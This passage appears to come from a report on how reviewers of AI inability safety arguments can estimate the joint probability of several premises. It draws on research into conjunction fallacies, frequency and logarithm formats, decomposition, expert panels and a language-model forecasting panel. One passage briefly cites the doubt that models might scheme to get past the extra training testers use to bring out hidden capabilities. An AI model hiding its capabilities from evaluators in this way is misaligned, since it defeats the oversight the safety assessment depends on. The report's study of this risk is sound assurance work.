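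Group discussion would reduce random differences between people, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. A panel with equal numbers of Fischhoff's coherent and noncoherent subjects would average 0.34 for spinners with a true joint probability of 0.125, which is much worse than the coherent subjects would do alone. Discussion might do more than averaging if the coherent members can explain their reasoning. The physicians who discussed their own answers did not defend them, so a colleague who points out that a joint estimate of 0.90 is higher than the probability of the weakest premise will probably persuade the others. A colleague who objects to 0.80 has a harder task, because the others can reply that the premises are linked, and they may be right.

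Safety arguments differ from laboratory tasks most in length. The tasks mostly had two or three parts, but Graydon and Holloway note that a full safety argument might have thousands of reasoning steps and citations of evidence. An assessor who averaged the probabilities in such a long argument would be very wrong. One who multiplied them might be too, since small errors in thousands of conditional probabilities would compound into a large one. A short inability argument with strong premises leaves much less room for error.

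## Rewording the question about the joint probability

The wording of a question can change an assessor's answer even if the evidence stays the same. In the five-premise example, the obvious question is "How likely is it that all five premises hold?" If the premises are independent and have probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95, the answer is 0.62. A reviewer could instead ask for a number out of 100, for a logarithm, or for the chance that at least one premise is false, but the assessor would still be judging the whole argument at once.

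Rewording the question can stop people from rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, or it can bring their estimates closer to the correct figure. Many experiments measured only the first effect. If the correct joint probability is 0.62 and the least probable premise has a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, an assessor who lowers an estimate from 0.90 to 0.80 no longer commits the conjunction fallacy but is still 0.18 too high.

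### How many out of 100?

The frequency version of the question would be "Imagine 100 inability arguments whose premises are as well supported as these. In how many would all five premises hold?" The answer is 62 if the premises are independent.

Tversky and Kahneman reported the first results with this kind of wording. They asked students without statistical training how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Some students answered in percentages and others in numbers out of 100 men. Some also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before they judged the combination.

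| Form of the question | Share who committed the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate question about age | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with a separate question about age | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman thought that mentioning 100 men leads people to picture groups and see that the older men with heart attacks are only some of the men with heart attacks. Their attempts to correct the Linda answers had worked much less well. They suspected that people find the conjunction rule easier to apply to groups of concrete things than to combinations of properties. "All five premises hold" describes properties of one argument, so on this account the ordinary question is more like the Linda problem than the health survey.

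Hertwig and Gigerenzer then reworded the Linda problem itself to ask for counts. They described 200 women who shared Linda's history and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. In one experiment none of the 20 students broke the conjunction rule, and in another three of 23 did. With the usual question, between 82% and 88% of their students broke it.

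To find out which change mattered, Hertwig and Gigerenzer varied the question. When they described only Linda and then asked students to imagine 200 women like her, 20% broke the conjunction rule. When students chose how many women to imagine, 16% did. But when the researchers described the 200 women and asked for the *probability* that Linda, picked from them at random, was a bank teller, 67% broke the rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the word "frequency" helps because it has fewer meanings than "probability". When they asked 20 students to paraphrase "frequency", 54 of the 55 paraphrases were about numbers or proportions.

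Part of the improvement comes from how people answer. The usual Linda problem asks them to rank the statements, while the frequency version asks for estimates. *Many reasons or just one* (Hertwig and Chase, 1998) compared the two. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, that paper's three studies covered 460 people, and the fallacy was about 30 percentage points less common when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked the statements. That is a little under half of the 70-point gap between the usual Linda problem and the frequency version. A reviewer who asks for a number may therefore get some of the benefit whatever the wording.

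Other researchers' results with frequencies vary widely. Among the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the rate of fallacies fell from 73% to 23% across seven problems in one, from 59% to 35% in another, and only from 85% to 81% in a third. They attribute much of this variation to differences between the questions. For instance, the researchers in the second study gave frequencies as evidence but still asked for probabilities. That explanation fits the 67% result, although Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed it after seeing the data.

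Wedell and Moro (2008), in *Testing boundary conditions for the conjunction fallacy*, varied the wording, how people answered and the type of event in the same experiments. Their problems included conjunctions of two likely events, the type closest to a safety argument. The problems offered three options so that people would not misread the single event. Some of the changes reduced the errors, but none removed them.

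#### When people see only the conjunction

Frequency wording protects people much less when they cannot compare the conjunction with its parts. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked students how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel were seven-letter words ending in "ing", and how many were seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average estimates were 425 for the "ing" words and 212 for the larger class. When one group answered both, the averages were 282 and 457, and 26% of the students still gave the "ing" words the higher estimate.

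The opposing sides in the dispute over frequencies ran a joint study, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The wording of the conjunction affected the results, and the two sides still disagreed afterwards. Chandrashekar and colleagues later replicated the conjunction effect in the Linda problem.

A reviewer who reads a summary and then answers one question about the whole argument is in a similar position to the students who judged only one class of words. The question "In how many of 100 such arguments would all five premises hold?" will probably work better if the page also lists the five premises and their probabilities.

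#### Fallacies and overestimation

These experiments could not show whether frequency wording makes estimates more accurate, because nobody knows how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. To measure accuracy, researchers need events whose probabilities are known, such as drawing marbles or spinning a spinner.

In the marble experiment, Nilsson and colleagues explained probability to their students as a frequency, telling them, for example, that a probability of 0.28 means that 28% of the marbles would be solid if the drawing went on forever. The students still overestimated the probability of pairs of marbles by a wide margin. Fischhoff's instructions for the spinners also described small chances as a number of times in 1,000 spins. Neither experiment tested the frequency question directly, because neither asked for a count out of 100, but they suggest that understanding a probability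 as a frequency is not enough to prevent overestimation.

### Which hundred arguments?

An argument about one AI system has its own threat model, tests and deployment plan, so 100 copies of it are harder to imagine than 200 women who share Linda's history. The assessor has to invent a reference class, and two assessors may invent different ones.

Two assessors who agree completely about the argument in front of them might still answer 80 and 50, because one imagines 100 arguments by well-run teams and the other imagines 100 arguments by all developers. The reviewer can reduce this problem by describing which arguments to imagine: "Imagine 100 inability arguments about different AI systems. In each, a team like this one did the work, and the evidence for every premise is as strong as it is here. In how many would all five premises hold?"

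Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students did well even when they chose the size of the group themselves, so people can give coherent answers about a loosely specified class. But the students all imagined women who fitted the same character sketch. A safety case is much longer, and assessors could disagree about which of its features the other 99 arguments should share.

The assessor's answer about the 100 imagined arguments also reflects only what the assessor already believes, so it can't replace evidence from a real record of how earlier inability claims turned out.

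Counting can make dependence easier to think about, though. An assessor can ask whether the ten arguments with a faulty threat model are mostly among the 15 with inadequate capability elicitation. This use of frequencies seems sensible but is untested here, since the experiments above combined only two conditions.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, started from the idea that people combine numbers by adjusting their estimate after each one. This works for sums, because adding 0.1 is the same step whatever came before. It does not work for products, because the correct adjustment depends on the earlier number. Multiplying by 0.1 lowers an estimate of 0.9 by 0.81, but lowers an estimate of 0.5 by 0.45. People who make the same adjustment each time end up with something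 like an average.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a number, in base 10, is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0, a probability of 0.1 has a logarithm of −1, and a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of −2. For independent events:

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B)

The five-premise example converts as follows:

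| Premise | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the routes to harm | 0.90 | −0.046 |
| The test tasks stand in for the real harm | 0.90 | −0.046 |
| Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.85 | −0.071 |
| The evaluators measured the results correctly | 0.95 | −0.022 |
| The finding holds for the whole deployment | 0.95 | −0.022 |
| All five | 0.62 | −0.207 |

The question then becomes "The premises have log probabilities of −0.046, −0.046, −0.071, −0.022 and −0.022. What is the log probability that all five hold?" The assessor adds the numbers to get −0.207 and uses a conversion table to find the probability, 0.62. Like multiplying the probabilities, this is correct only if the premises are independent or each probability is conditional on the premises before it.

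#### The experiment with two viruses

Juslin and colleagues tested the format on 30 students. Each student read 20 descriptions giving the probabilities that a patient had each of two viruses, and estimated the probability that the patient had both. The researchers said that the two viruses were uncorrelated. Half the students worked with ordinary probabilities and half with logarithms. All of them first made their estimates using an explanation of the two scales, then made them again after reading how to combine the numbers, with examples.

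| | Fallacies before the rule | Fallacies after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 18% | 6.7% | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Logarithms | 25% | 1.4% | 0.018 | 0.003 |

Before the students learned the rule, those given logarithms did not differ significantly from the others in fallacy rates or errors. Once they knew to add the logarithms, their answers were almost perfect and clearly better than the others'.

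People need the instruction because they may average the logarithms instead of adding them. In the five-premise example, the average logarithm is −0.041, which converts back to 0.91. An assessor who averaged the logarithms would overestimate the joint probability as badly as if they had not used logarithms at all.

This is good evidence that multiplication is part of the difficulty, but it is limited evidence for using logarithms in safety reviews. The students combined only two numbers, which the researchers supplied and guaranteed were independent. Juslin and colleagues were mainly testing their theory and did not present logarithms as a practical remedy, although they suggest that training people to use them might help in tasks such as adding up risks. An assessor with a conversion table probably also has a calculator and could multiply the probabilities directly.

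A reviewer can get most of the advantage of addition by adding the doubts about the premises instead of logarithms. When a premise is nearly certain, the logarithm of its probability is almost proportional to the doubt about it. The doubts about the five premises are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which total 0.45. The natural logarithms of their probabilities (base 2.718 instead of 10), without the minus signs, are 0.105, 0.105, 0.163, 0.051 and 0.051, which total 0.476. Subtracting the total doubt from one gives the lower bound of 0.55 on the joint probability.

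### Asking for the chance of failure

A reviewer could also ask, "What is the chance that at least one of the five premises is false?" This looks like a good way to make an assessor think critically. If the premises are independent, the correct answer is 0.38.

But asking for the probability that at least one premise is false may give false reassurance. People underestimate disjunctions, as Bar-Hillel's and Fischhoff's subjects did, for much the same reasons that they overestimate conjunctions. An assessor who anchors on the separate doubts about each premise might answer 0.20. This is equivalent to a joint probability of 0.80, but admitting a one-in-five chance of failure can sound frank and careful.

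#### Naming the failures

The phrase "at least one premise is false" covers five quite different failures without naming them. A reviewer could name them by asking, "What is the chance that the threat model missed a route to harm, or the test tasks did not stand in for the real harm, or capability elicitation fell short, or the evaluators measured the results wrongly, or the finding will not hold for the whole deployment?" Both wordings describe the same event, so the reviewer should give it the same probability.

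Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why the answer would probably be higher. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one possibility against its alternative is:

support for the possibility ÷ (support for the possibility + support for the alternative)

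People tend to judge a possibility more likely when its parts are named, because the names remind them of cases they had overlooked or make those cases more vivid. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, for example, people attributed a larger total share of deaths to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes than to "natural causes" as a single category.

Suppose the assessor gives 80 units of support to "all five premises hold" and 20 to "at least one premise is false". The judged chance of failure is then 20 ÷ 100, or 0.20. If naming the five failures doubles the support for failure to 40, the judged chance rises to 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, which is much closer to 0.38. The units are invented to illustrate how listing the failures could correct an underestimate.

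However, the correction can go past the right figure. If a critic names 20 kinds of failure and the support for failure rises to 120, the judged chance becomes 0.60. Support theory describes how people respond to lists, and it gives no reason to expect a longer list to be more accurate. A list of trivial failures might even lower the judged chance that an argument fails, since Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that naming the quick parts of a task lowered people's time estimates.

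Simply asking for the probability of failure instead of success should change little. According to support theory, the judged probabilities of two opposite possibilities add up to one if their descriptions stay the same. An assessor who says 0.80 when asked about success would then say 0.20 when asked about failure. If the two answers do not add up to one, at least one of them is wrong, and the reviewer can ask the assessor to reconsider.

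#### Failures missing from the list

The five named failures may not be the only ones. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people respond to an incomplete list. Their fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, showed why a car might not start. It had branches for specific problems, such as those with the battery or the fuel system, and one for all other problems.

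Some people saw the full tree and others saw one with several main branches removed. People who saw the shorter tree should have moved the share of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved far too little of it. Car experts were also insensitive to the missing branches. Showing one cause as two separate branches made people think it was more important.

The participants were dividing up the causes of a failure that had already happened, so the study shows that lists affect how people distribute failures among causes. It does not measure how likely people think a failure is, though support theory gives reason to expect a similar effect on that judgement.

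An unwritten assumption in an inability argument is the equivalent of a removed branch. A reviewer can end the list with "or the argument fails for some other reason", but the car experiment suggests that assessors would give this item too little weight. Looking for specific missing failures would help more. If the question includes failures beyond the five premises, the correct answer is also higher than 0.38.

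### Teaching the rule

Another approach is to keep the ordinary question and teach assessors to answer it. In the percentage version of the health survey, 28% of the Stanford students who had taken statistics committed the fallacy, compared with 65% of students without training. The two groups came from different universities, so Tversky and Kahneman's comparison does not isolate the effect of the courses. Most of Nilsson and colleagues' students had taken a statistics course, but they still often committed the fallacy.

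Teaching the rule directly worked better in the virus experiment, where the rate of fallacies among students with ordinary probabilities fell from 18% to 6.7%. But these students were judging the same 20 descriptions for the second time, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It was also clear when to use the rule, because the numbers were on the page and the events were independent.

Juslin and colleagues found much less benefit with a harder problem, in which students had to work out how likely a person with a positive test result was to have a disease. This requires combining three probabilities: how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test is positive for healthy people. Students who had read how to do the calculation, with an example, gave exactly right answers only 3% of the time, compared with 1% for students without that instruction. The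 instructed students got closer to the right answers, but apparently by changing how much weight they gave each number in a sum, not by multiplying.

Practice had a similar effect. In another experiment, students solved 180 such problems and saw the correct answer after each one. Those using ordinary probabilities improved early, then levelled off at about the best accuracy a weighted sum can achieve. Their median error in the final test was 0.137, compared with 0.012 for students who practised with a logarithmic version that needed only addition.

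Calculating a joint probability takes more steps for five premises than for two viruses, so an assessor who knows the rule but works in their head may also fall back on a rough average. Assessors lack the immediate feedback that these students had.

### Ranking the wordings

The table puts first the wording with the strongest evidence that it reduces conjunction fallacies. The order would be different for accuracy.

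| Wording | Fewer conjunction fallacies? | Closer to a known correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A number out of 100, with the parts also in view | Yes in most studies, often by 40 points or more | Not measured |
| Logarithms, with an instruction to add | Yes, from 25% to 1.4% in one small experiment | Yes, in the same experiment |
| Ordinary probabilities, after teaching the rule | Yes, from 18% to 6.7% in that experiment | Yes for two numbers, only partly for three |
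| The chance of failure, with the failures named | Not measured | Unknown; it probably raises the estimate, perhaps too far |
| The chance that at least one premise is false | Not measured | Probably not, since people underestimate disjunctions |

Frequency wording is the easiest change to make and has been studied far more than the others. It should make an answer of 0.90 for the five-premise argument less common, at least when the assessor can see that one premise has a probability of 0.85. The experiments give no comparable reason to expect it to lower an answer of 0.80 to 0.62.

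Of the changes described here, only logarithms and teaching brought people closer to a correct answer. The researchers measured the size of the error in either direction, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from reducing overestimation. Both changes worked by getting people to calculate from probabilities the researchers supplied, so they are weak evidence about an assessor who reads 200 pages and then forms an overall impression.

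## Asking about each premise and calculating the joint probability

However a reviewer words the question, an assessor who judges the whole argument at once has to combine the premises in their head. The reviewer can instead ask about each premise separately, then either let the assessor combine the probabilities while looking at them or combine them with a calculator.

### Keeping the parts in view

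In a second marble experiment, with 41 students in Basel, Nilsson and colleagues tested whether keeping the figures in view helps. The students watched samples from four boxes, in which 25%, 40%, 65% and 85% of the marbles were coloured. They estimated the chance of drawing a coloured marble from each box, then the chances for pairs of marbles from two boxes, and did all this three times. For 20 students, the screen kept showing their own estimate on each box, while the other 21 had to remember theirs.

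| | From memory | Own estimates in view |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimation of pairs | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Estimates that were conjunction fallacies | 58% | 41% |
| Correlation with the true probabilities | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Students whose answers fitted averaging better than multiplying | 18 of 21 | 10 of 20 |

Students who could see their own figures overestimated the joint probability by less than half as much as students who could not. They also committed fewer conjunction fallacies, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). In the last round, eight of the 20 students with figures in view committed the fallacy in less than 10% of their answers, and six committed it in more than 90%. Those six gave the most consistent answers from round to round, so they were apparently following an incorrect rule. Students who averaged the probabilities committed the fallacy more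 often with the figures in view than without them. An assessor who averages may likewise average more precisely when all five premise probabilities are on the page.

The experiment also compared two small groups of different students. In the first round, the students with the display estimated the single boxes more accurately, with a typical error of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the others. The display is very unlikely to have helped with that. These students may have been more careful or more able from the start, in which case the display helped less than the table suggests.

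### Calculating instead of judging

If half of the people who can see the separate probabilities still average them, the reviewer has good reason to multiply the probabilities for them. Nilsson and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have one attribute, another attribute, and both. People's estimates for both correlated very strongly with the product of their own two separate estimates, but were systematically higher. Using the products instead would have lowered the estimates while keeping the cases in much the same order. Wyer had no true probabilities to compare with, so his study does not show that the products were more accurate.

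The premises of an inability argument are rarely independent, so the reviewer should ask how likely each one is, assuming the earlier ones hold. For the third premise, the reviewer could ask, "Suppose an outside audit has confirmed that the threat model covers the routes to harm and that the test tasks stand in for the real harm. How likely is it that capability elicitation was adequate?" The question mentions an audit because people tend to adjust too little for things they only suppose, though an imagined audit may not work as well as a real one.

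The reviewer can check each answer by working out what it implies about the opposite case. Take the assessor whose conditional probabilities multiplied to 0.80. This assessor gave the first two premises a joint probability of 0.873, put capability elicitation at 0.94 if both hold, and put it at 0.85 overall. The overall figure has to be a weighted average of the two cases:

0.85 = 0.873 × 0.94 + 0.127 × (probability if at least one of the two is false)

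The missing probability is 0.23, so the assessor must believe that a team with a faulty threat model or poor test tasks would get capability elicitation right less than a quarter of the time. If the assessor thinks such a team would get it right about half the time, and keeps the overall probability at 0.85, they must lower the 0.94 to 0.90. The joint probability then falls from 0.80 to 0.77.

#### Asking about a common cause

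Long chains of suppositions are hard to keep in mind. If the main reason for the premises to stand or fall together is the quality of the team's work, the reviewer can ask about that directly. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that the team was skilled and had enough time at 0.80, then rates each premise for both cases:

| Premise | If the team was skilled and had time | If not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
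| The threat model covers the routes to harm | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The test tasks stand in for the real harm | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| The evaluators measured the results correctly | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| The finding holds for the whole deployment | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The joint probability is 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.15, or about 0.70. This result is correct only if nothing else links the premises, but the assessor never has to suppose more than one thing at a time.

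*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments that tested a similar method on single events. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by estimating probabilities conditional on a related event. Estimates calculated from the conditional probabilities were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper attributes this to the calculation, which reduces random errors and makes the answers less extreme. This is good support for asking the common-cause question about one premise, but weaker support for multiplying five premises, because errors in the parts even out in a weighted average and build up in a product.

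### Errors that the calculation passes on

Multiplying cannot correct premise ratings that are too high. Five independent premises rated 0.90 when they deserve 0.80 give 0.59 instead of 0.33.

Random errors distort the result less because some of them cancel. A 1988 paper, *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derives a formula for the random error in a calculated probability, based on the characteristics of the component estimates, and compares that error with the error in a direct estimate. In the five-premise example, if each rating is typically off by 0.05 in either direction, the product is typically off by about 0.08. Calculating therefore gives a steadier figure only if the assessor's direct estimates typically vary by more than 0.08.

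### Tests of splitting a judgement

Decision analysts call this approach decomposition and have recommended it since the 1960s because they think small questions are easier to answer than large ones. Experiments have supported it less than this reasoning would suggest.

The closest test to a safety review is by Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. In their study, 36 people forecast real events, both singly and in combination. The researchers also calculated the probability of each combination from each person's plain and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated (matched to how often things happened) than the direct ones, and no better at separating likely combinations from unlikely ones. Wright and colleagues concluded that untrained forecasters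 may do as well by judging a complex combination directly. They also found that 29 of the 36 people were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds, so a reviewer should ask for probabilities.

This is hard to reconcile with the marble experiments, where people judged the parts well but the combinations badly. The forecasters may have rated the parts poorly, so that combining their ratings correctly helped little. The premises of a safety argument are more like forecasts than like marbles, because nobody can estimate the probability that a threat model is adequate by observing 100 samples.

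*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) tested estimates of quantities instead of probabilities. Participants gave ranges of values for facts from an almanac. Some estimated each quantity directly, some estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither way of splitting significantly improved accuracy or calibration, but splitting changed the errors from underestimates to overestimates.

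MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit depends on the question. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and gave them ten quantities to estimate, either as a whole or in parts that are then multiplied. The error factor in the table is 2 for an estimate that is twice as large or half as large as the truth:

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Error factor, direct estimate | Error factor, calculated from parts |
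|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong advise splitting a question only if the answer is both uncertain and extreme and people can estimate the parts better than the whole. They also warn about errors in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high.

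A joint probability of 0.62 is not extreme, so these results give little reason to expect a large gain from calculating it. An assessor judging the probability of a one-in-a-million accident has more to gain. The warning about errors in the same direction applies strongly to a developer's team, whose optimism probably affects every premise. However, people who estimated the parts were slightly less overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9% were. People who estimated directly expected 39%, and 11% were.

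Calculating the joint probability reliably makes an assessor's figures consistent, but the evidence that it makes that probability more accurate is mixed. It still lets a reviewer who disagrees with a joint probability of 0.62 see which of the five premise probabilities to dispute.

### Several assessors

A panel can correct some errors that one assessor would make, provided its members do not copy each other. Each member should write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, since people adjust too little from any number they have been given. In the Delphi method, which forecasters often use, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

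The panel also has to decide what to combine. Suppose three specialists each have a serious doubt about a different premise:

| | Threat model | Test tasks | Capability elicitation | Measurement | Deployment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security expert | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Evaluation designer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
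| Median of the three | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

A chair who takes the median for each premise and multiplies the medians would report 0.77, although no panel member's own product is above 0.41. The correct figure is 0.11 if each specialist is right about their own field and 0.77 if all three doubts are mistaken. No formula can determine which doubts are justified, so the panel has to discuss them. At a minimum, it should record each member's own product next to the group's figure.

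An assessor who has made both a direct estimate and a calculated one has to reconcile them. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, a 1991 study by MacGregor and Lichtenstein gave people two estimates of the same quantity, made by different methods, and their revised answers generally fell between the two. An assessor who takes the midpoint of 0.80 and 0.62 gets 0.71, but still doesn't know whether the estimates differ because the premises are linked.

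### Language models as assessors

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the human panel with a language model, because human assessors' ratings vary a lot and are hard to reproduce. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each told to play one of 40 roles such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist. Each copy gave a probability, then saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise its own. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers was below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

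To validate the method, they used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had been settled, and all were posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's forecasts were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the Metaculus users, even though the users' forecasts were sometimes more than six months newer. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more (p = 0.053).

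Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely, however. If 40% of a set of questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated. The copies also share one set of training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different backgrounds. Every validation question concerned a single event, which doesn't test whether the model can estimate the probability of a conjunction.

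Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts that Goemans and colleagues had raised about their own cyber template. The panel put the chance that evaluators might bias the tasks under pressure at 66%, and the chance that serious attacks might stay undisclosed at 69%. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The panel gave 19% to the eighth doubt, that models might scheme to get past the extra training that testers use to bring out hidden capabilities. The estimates varied by only four to seven points over ten repetitions, but that doesn't show they are accurate. The panel could make the same mistake each time, and these doubts, unlike the Metaculus questions, have no known answers to check the estimates against.

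The joint probability depends heavily on how much the eight doubts overlap. If they were independent, the chance that none is justified would be about 0.03%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 27%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a real case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, so neither figure is an estimate for a finished argument.

A developer could ask a language model about single premises and multiply the probabilities in a spreadsheet. To test whether the model can be trusted with more, the developer could ask about the premises, the conditional probabilities and the joint probability in separate conversations and check whether the answers agree. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing the model's forecasts and reasons to human experts, who would add newer information and their own judgement. The experts should write down their own figures before seeing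 the model's.

### How far to trust the calculated figure

Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, concluded that calculating a trustworthy absolute figure may often be impractical.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents probability as one of four ways to examine a case. The others are checking that the reasoning is logically sound, having people challenge it, and assessing the risks that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, which roughly means that no new information would overturn the conclusion.

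They also ask how much the evidence has contributed to each premise. One measure is the difference between the probability of a claim with the evidence and without it:

P(claim given evidence) − P(claim)

Suppose an assessor thought correct measurement 0.90 likely before reading any records and 0.95 likely afterwards, and adequate capability elicitation 0.50 likely beforehand and 0.85 likely afterwards. The evidence added 0.05 to the first rating and 0.35 to the second. Capability elicitation has the better evidence despite its lower final rating, and the 0.95 mostly reflects what the assessor already believed. Comparing the ratings before and after addresses the error of rating a premise too high from the start, which multiplication carries into the joint probability. But Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how much weight the evidence needs.

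The same approach shows which extra evidence is worth collecting. A second result adds most when it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Suppose the probability that the developer's capability elicitation was adequate is 0.85, and an outside team also tries to raise the model's score and fails. Assume the team would fail 95% of the time if the elicitation was adequate. If the team uses different methods and would fail only 40% of the time if the elicitation was inadequate, its failure raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.93. If it uses the developer's own methods and would fail 90% of the time even if the elicitation was inadequate, the probability rises only to 0.86.

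If a developer needs a probability in the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to state it in the claim and argue for it there. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%. An inability argument might claim that at most one in 100 attempts by a non-expert would succeed with the system's help, and the developer would have to support that number with evidence. This makes the claim easier to test, but it leaves open how likely the argument for the claim is to be right.

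Bloomfield and Rushby's latest method allows for dependence between subclaims. It also accounts for how diverse the subclaims are and how each one removes doubts about the claim above it, but the result still depends on somebody's estimates.

Diemert and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't use probabilities. It counts the doubts identified and how many of them the developer has resolved, written for example as 14|16. This means that 14 out of 16 doubts are resolved, not that the probability is 0.875. Confidence grows as the developer resolves more doubts, but the measure does not define by how much, and one of the two open doubts could be fatal to the argument.

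### A review session for the five-premise example

A reviewer can put these methods together in one session of a few hours. The steps below have very different amounts of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the joint probability directly, without seeing the developer's figure | Anchoring experiments support hiding the figure; the direct estimate is only a reasonable basis for comparison |
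| 2. Assume the argument has failed, write down the likeliest reasons, and add any missing premise | Reasonable; studies of listing steps before estimating had mixed results |
| 3. Rate every premise on one page | Nilsson and colleagues' second experiment, with two parts |
| 4. Give conditional probabilities in two different orders | Only reasonable |
| 5. Let a spreadsheet calculate the product and the bounds | Correct as arithmetic; mixed evidence that the result is more accurate |
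| 6. Explain any gap between the direct and calculated figures in writing | Only reasonable |
| 7. Compare figures with other reviewers, then revise alone | Reasonable; common practice in forecasting |

The direct estimate comes first, even though people who judge a conjunction before its parts are incoherent more often. It records what the reviewer believed before doing any arithmetic. Suppose the estimate is 0.80 and the reviewer finds no missing premise in the second step. The reviewer then fills in the page. In the last column, the questions covered capability elicitation first, then measurement, deployment and the test tasks, and finally the threat model.

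| Premise | On its own | Given the premises above it | Given the premises asked earlier in the second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the routes to harm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The test tasks stand in for the real harm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Capability elicitation was adequate | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The evaluators measured the results correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The finding holds for the whole deployment | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
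| Product | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

All of these products lie between the bounds of 0.55 and 0.85. But 0.72 and 0.68 are estimates of the same joint probability, so at least one conditional probability is wrong. The reviewer decides that if the other four premises all hold, including the one about the test tasks, the threat model is very probably sound too, and raises that 0.93 to 0.97. The second order now gives 0.71, which is close enough to 0.72.

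The direct estimate of 0.80 is still higher than the product. The reviewer's written reason is that one experienced team did all the work. This is true, but the conditional probabilities already include it, which is why they multiply to 0.72 and not 0.62. To avoid counting it twice, the reviewer adopts 0.72. If the reason had been something the conditional probabilities missed, such as the same person designing the test tasks and leading the capability elicitation, the reviewer should have raised the relevant conditional probability and recalculated.

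An executive will also want to know the probability that the system lacks the dangerous capability. The reviewer thinks there is a 0.60 chance of that even if the argument fails, so the total probability is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.60, or about 0.89. The reviewer should report both 0.72 and 0.89, because 0.17 of the 0.89 comes from a belief about the system that the argument does not support.
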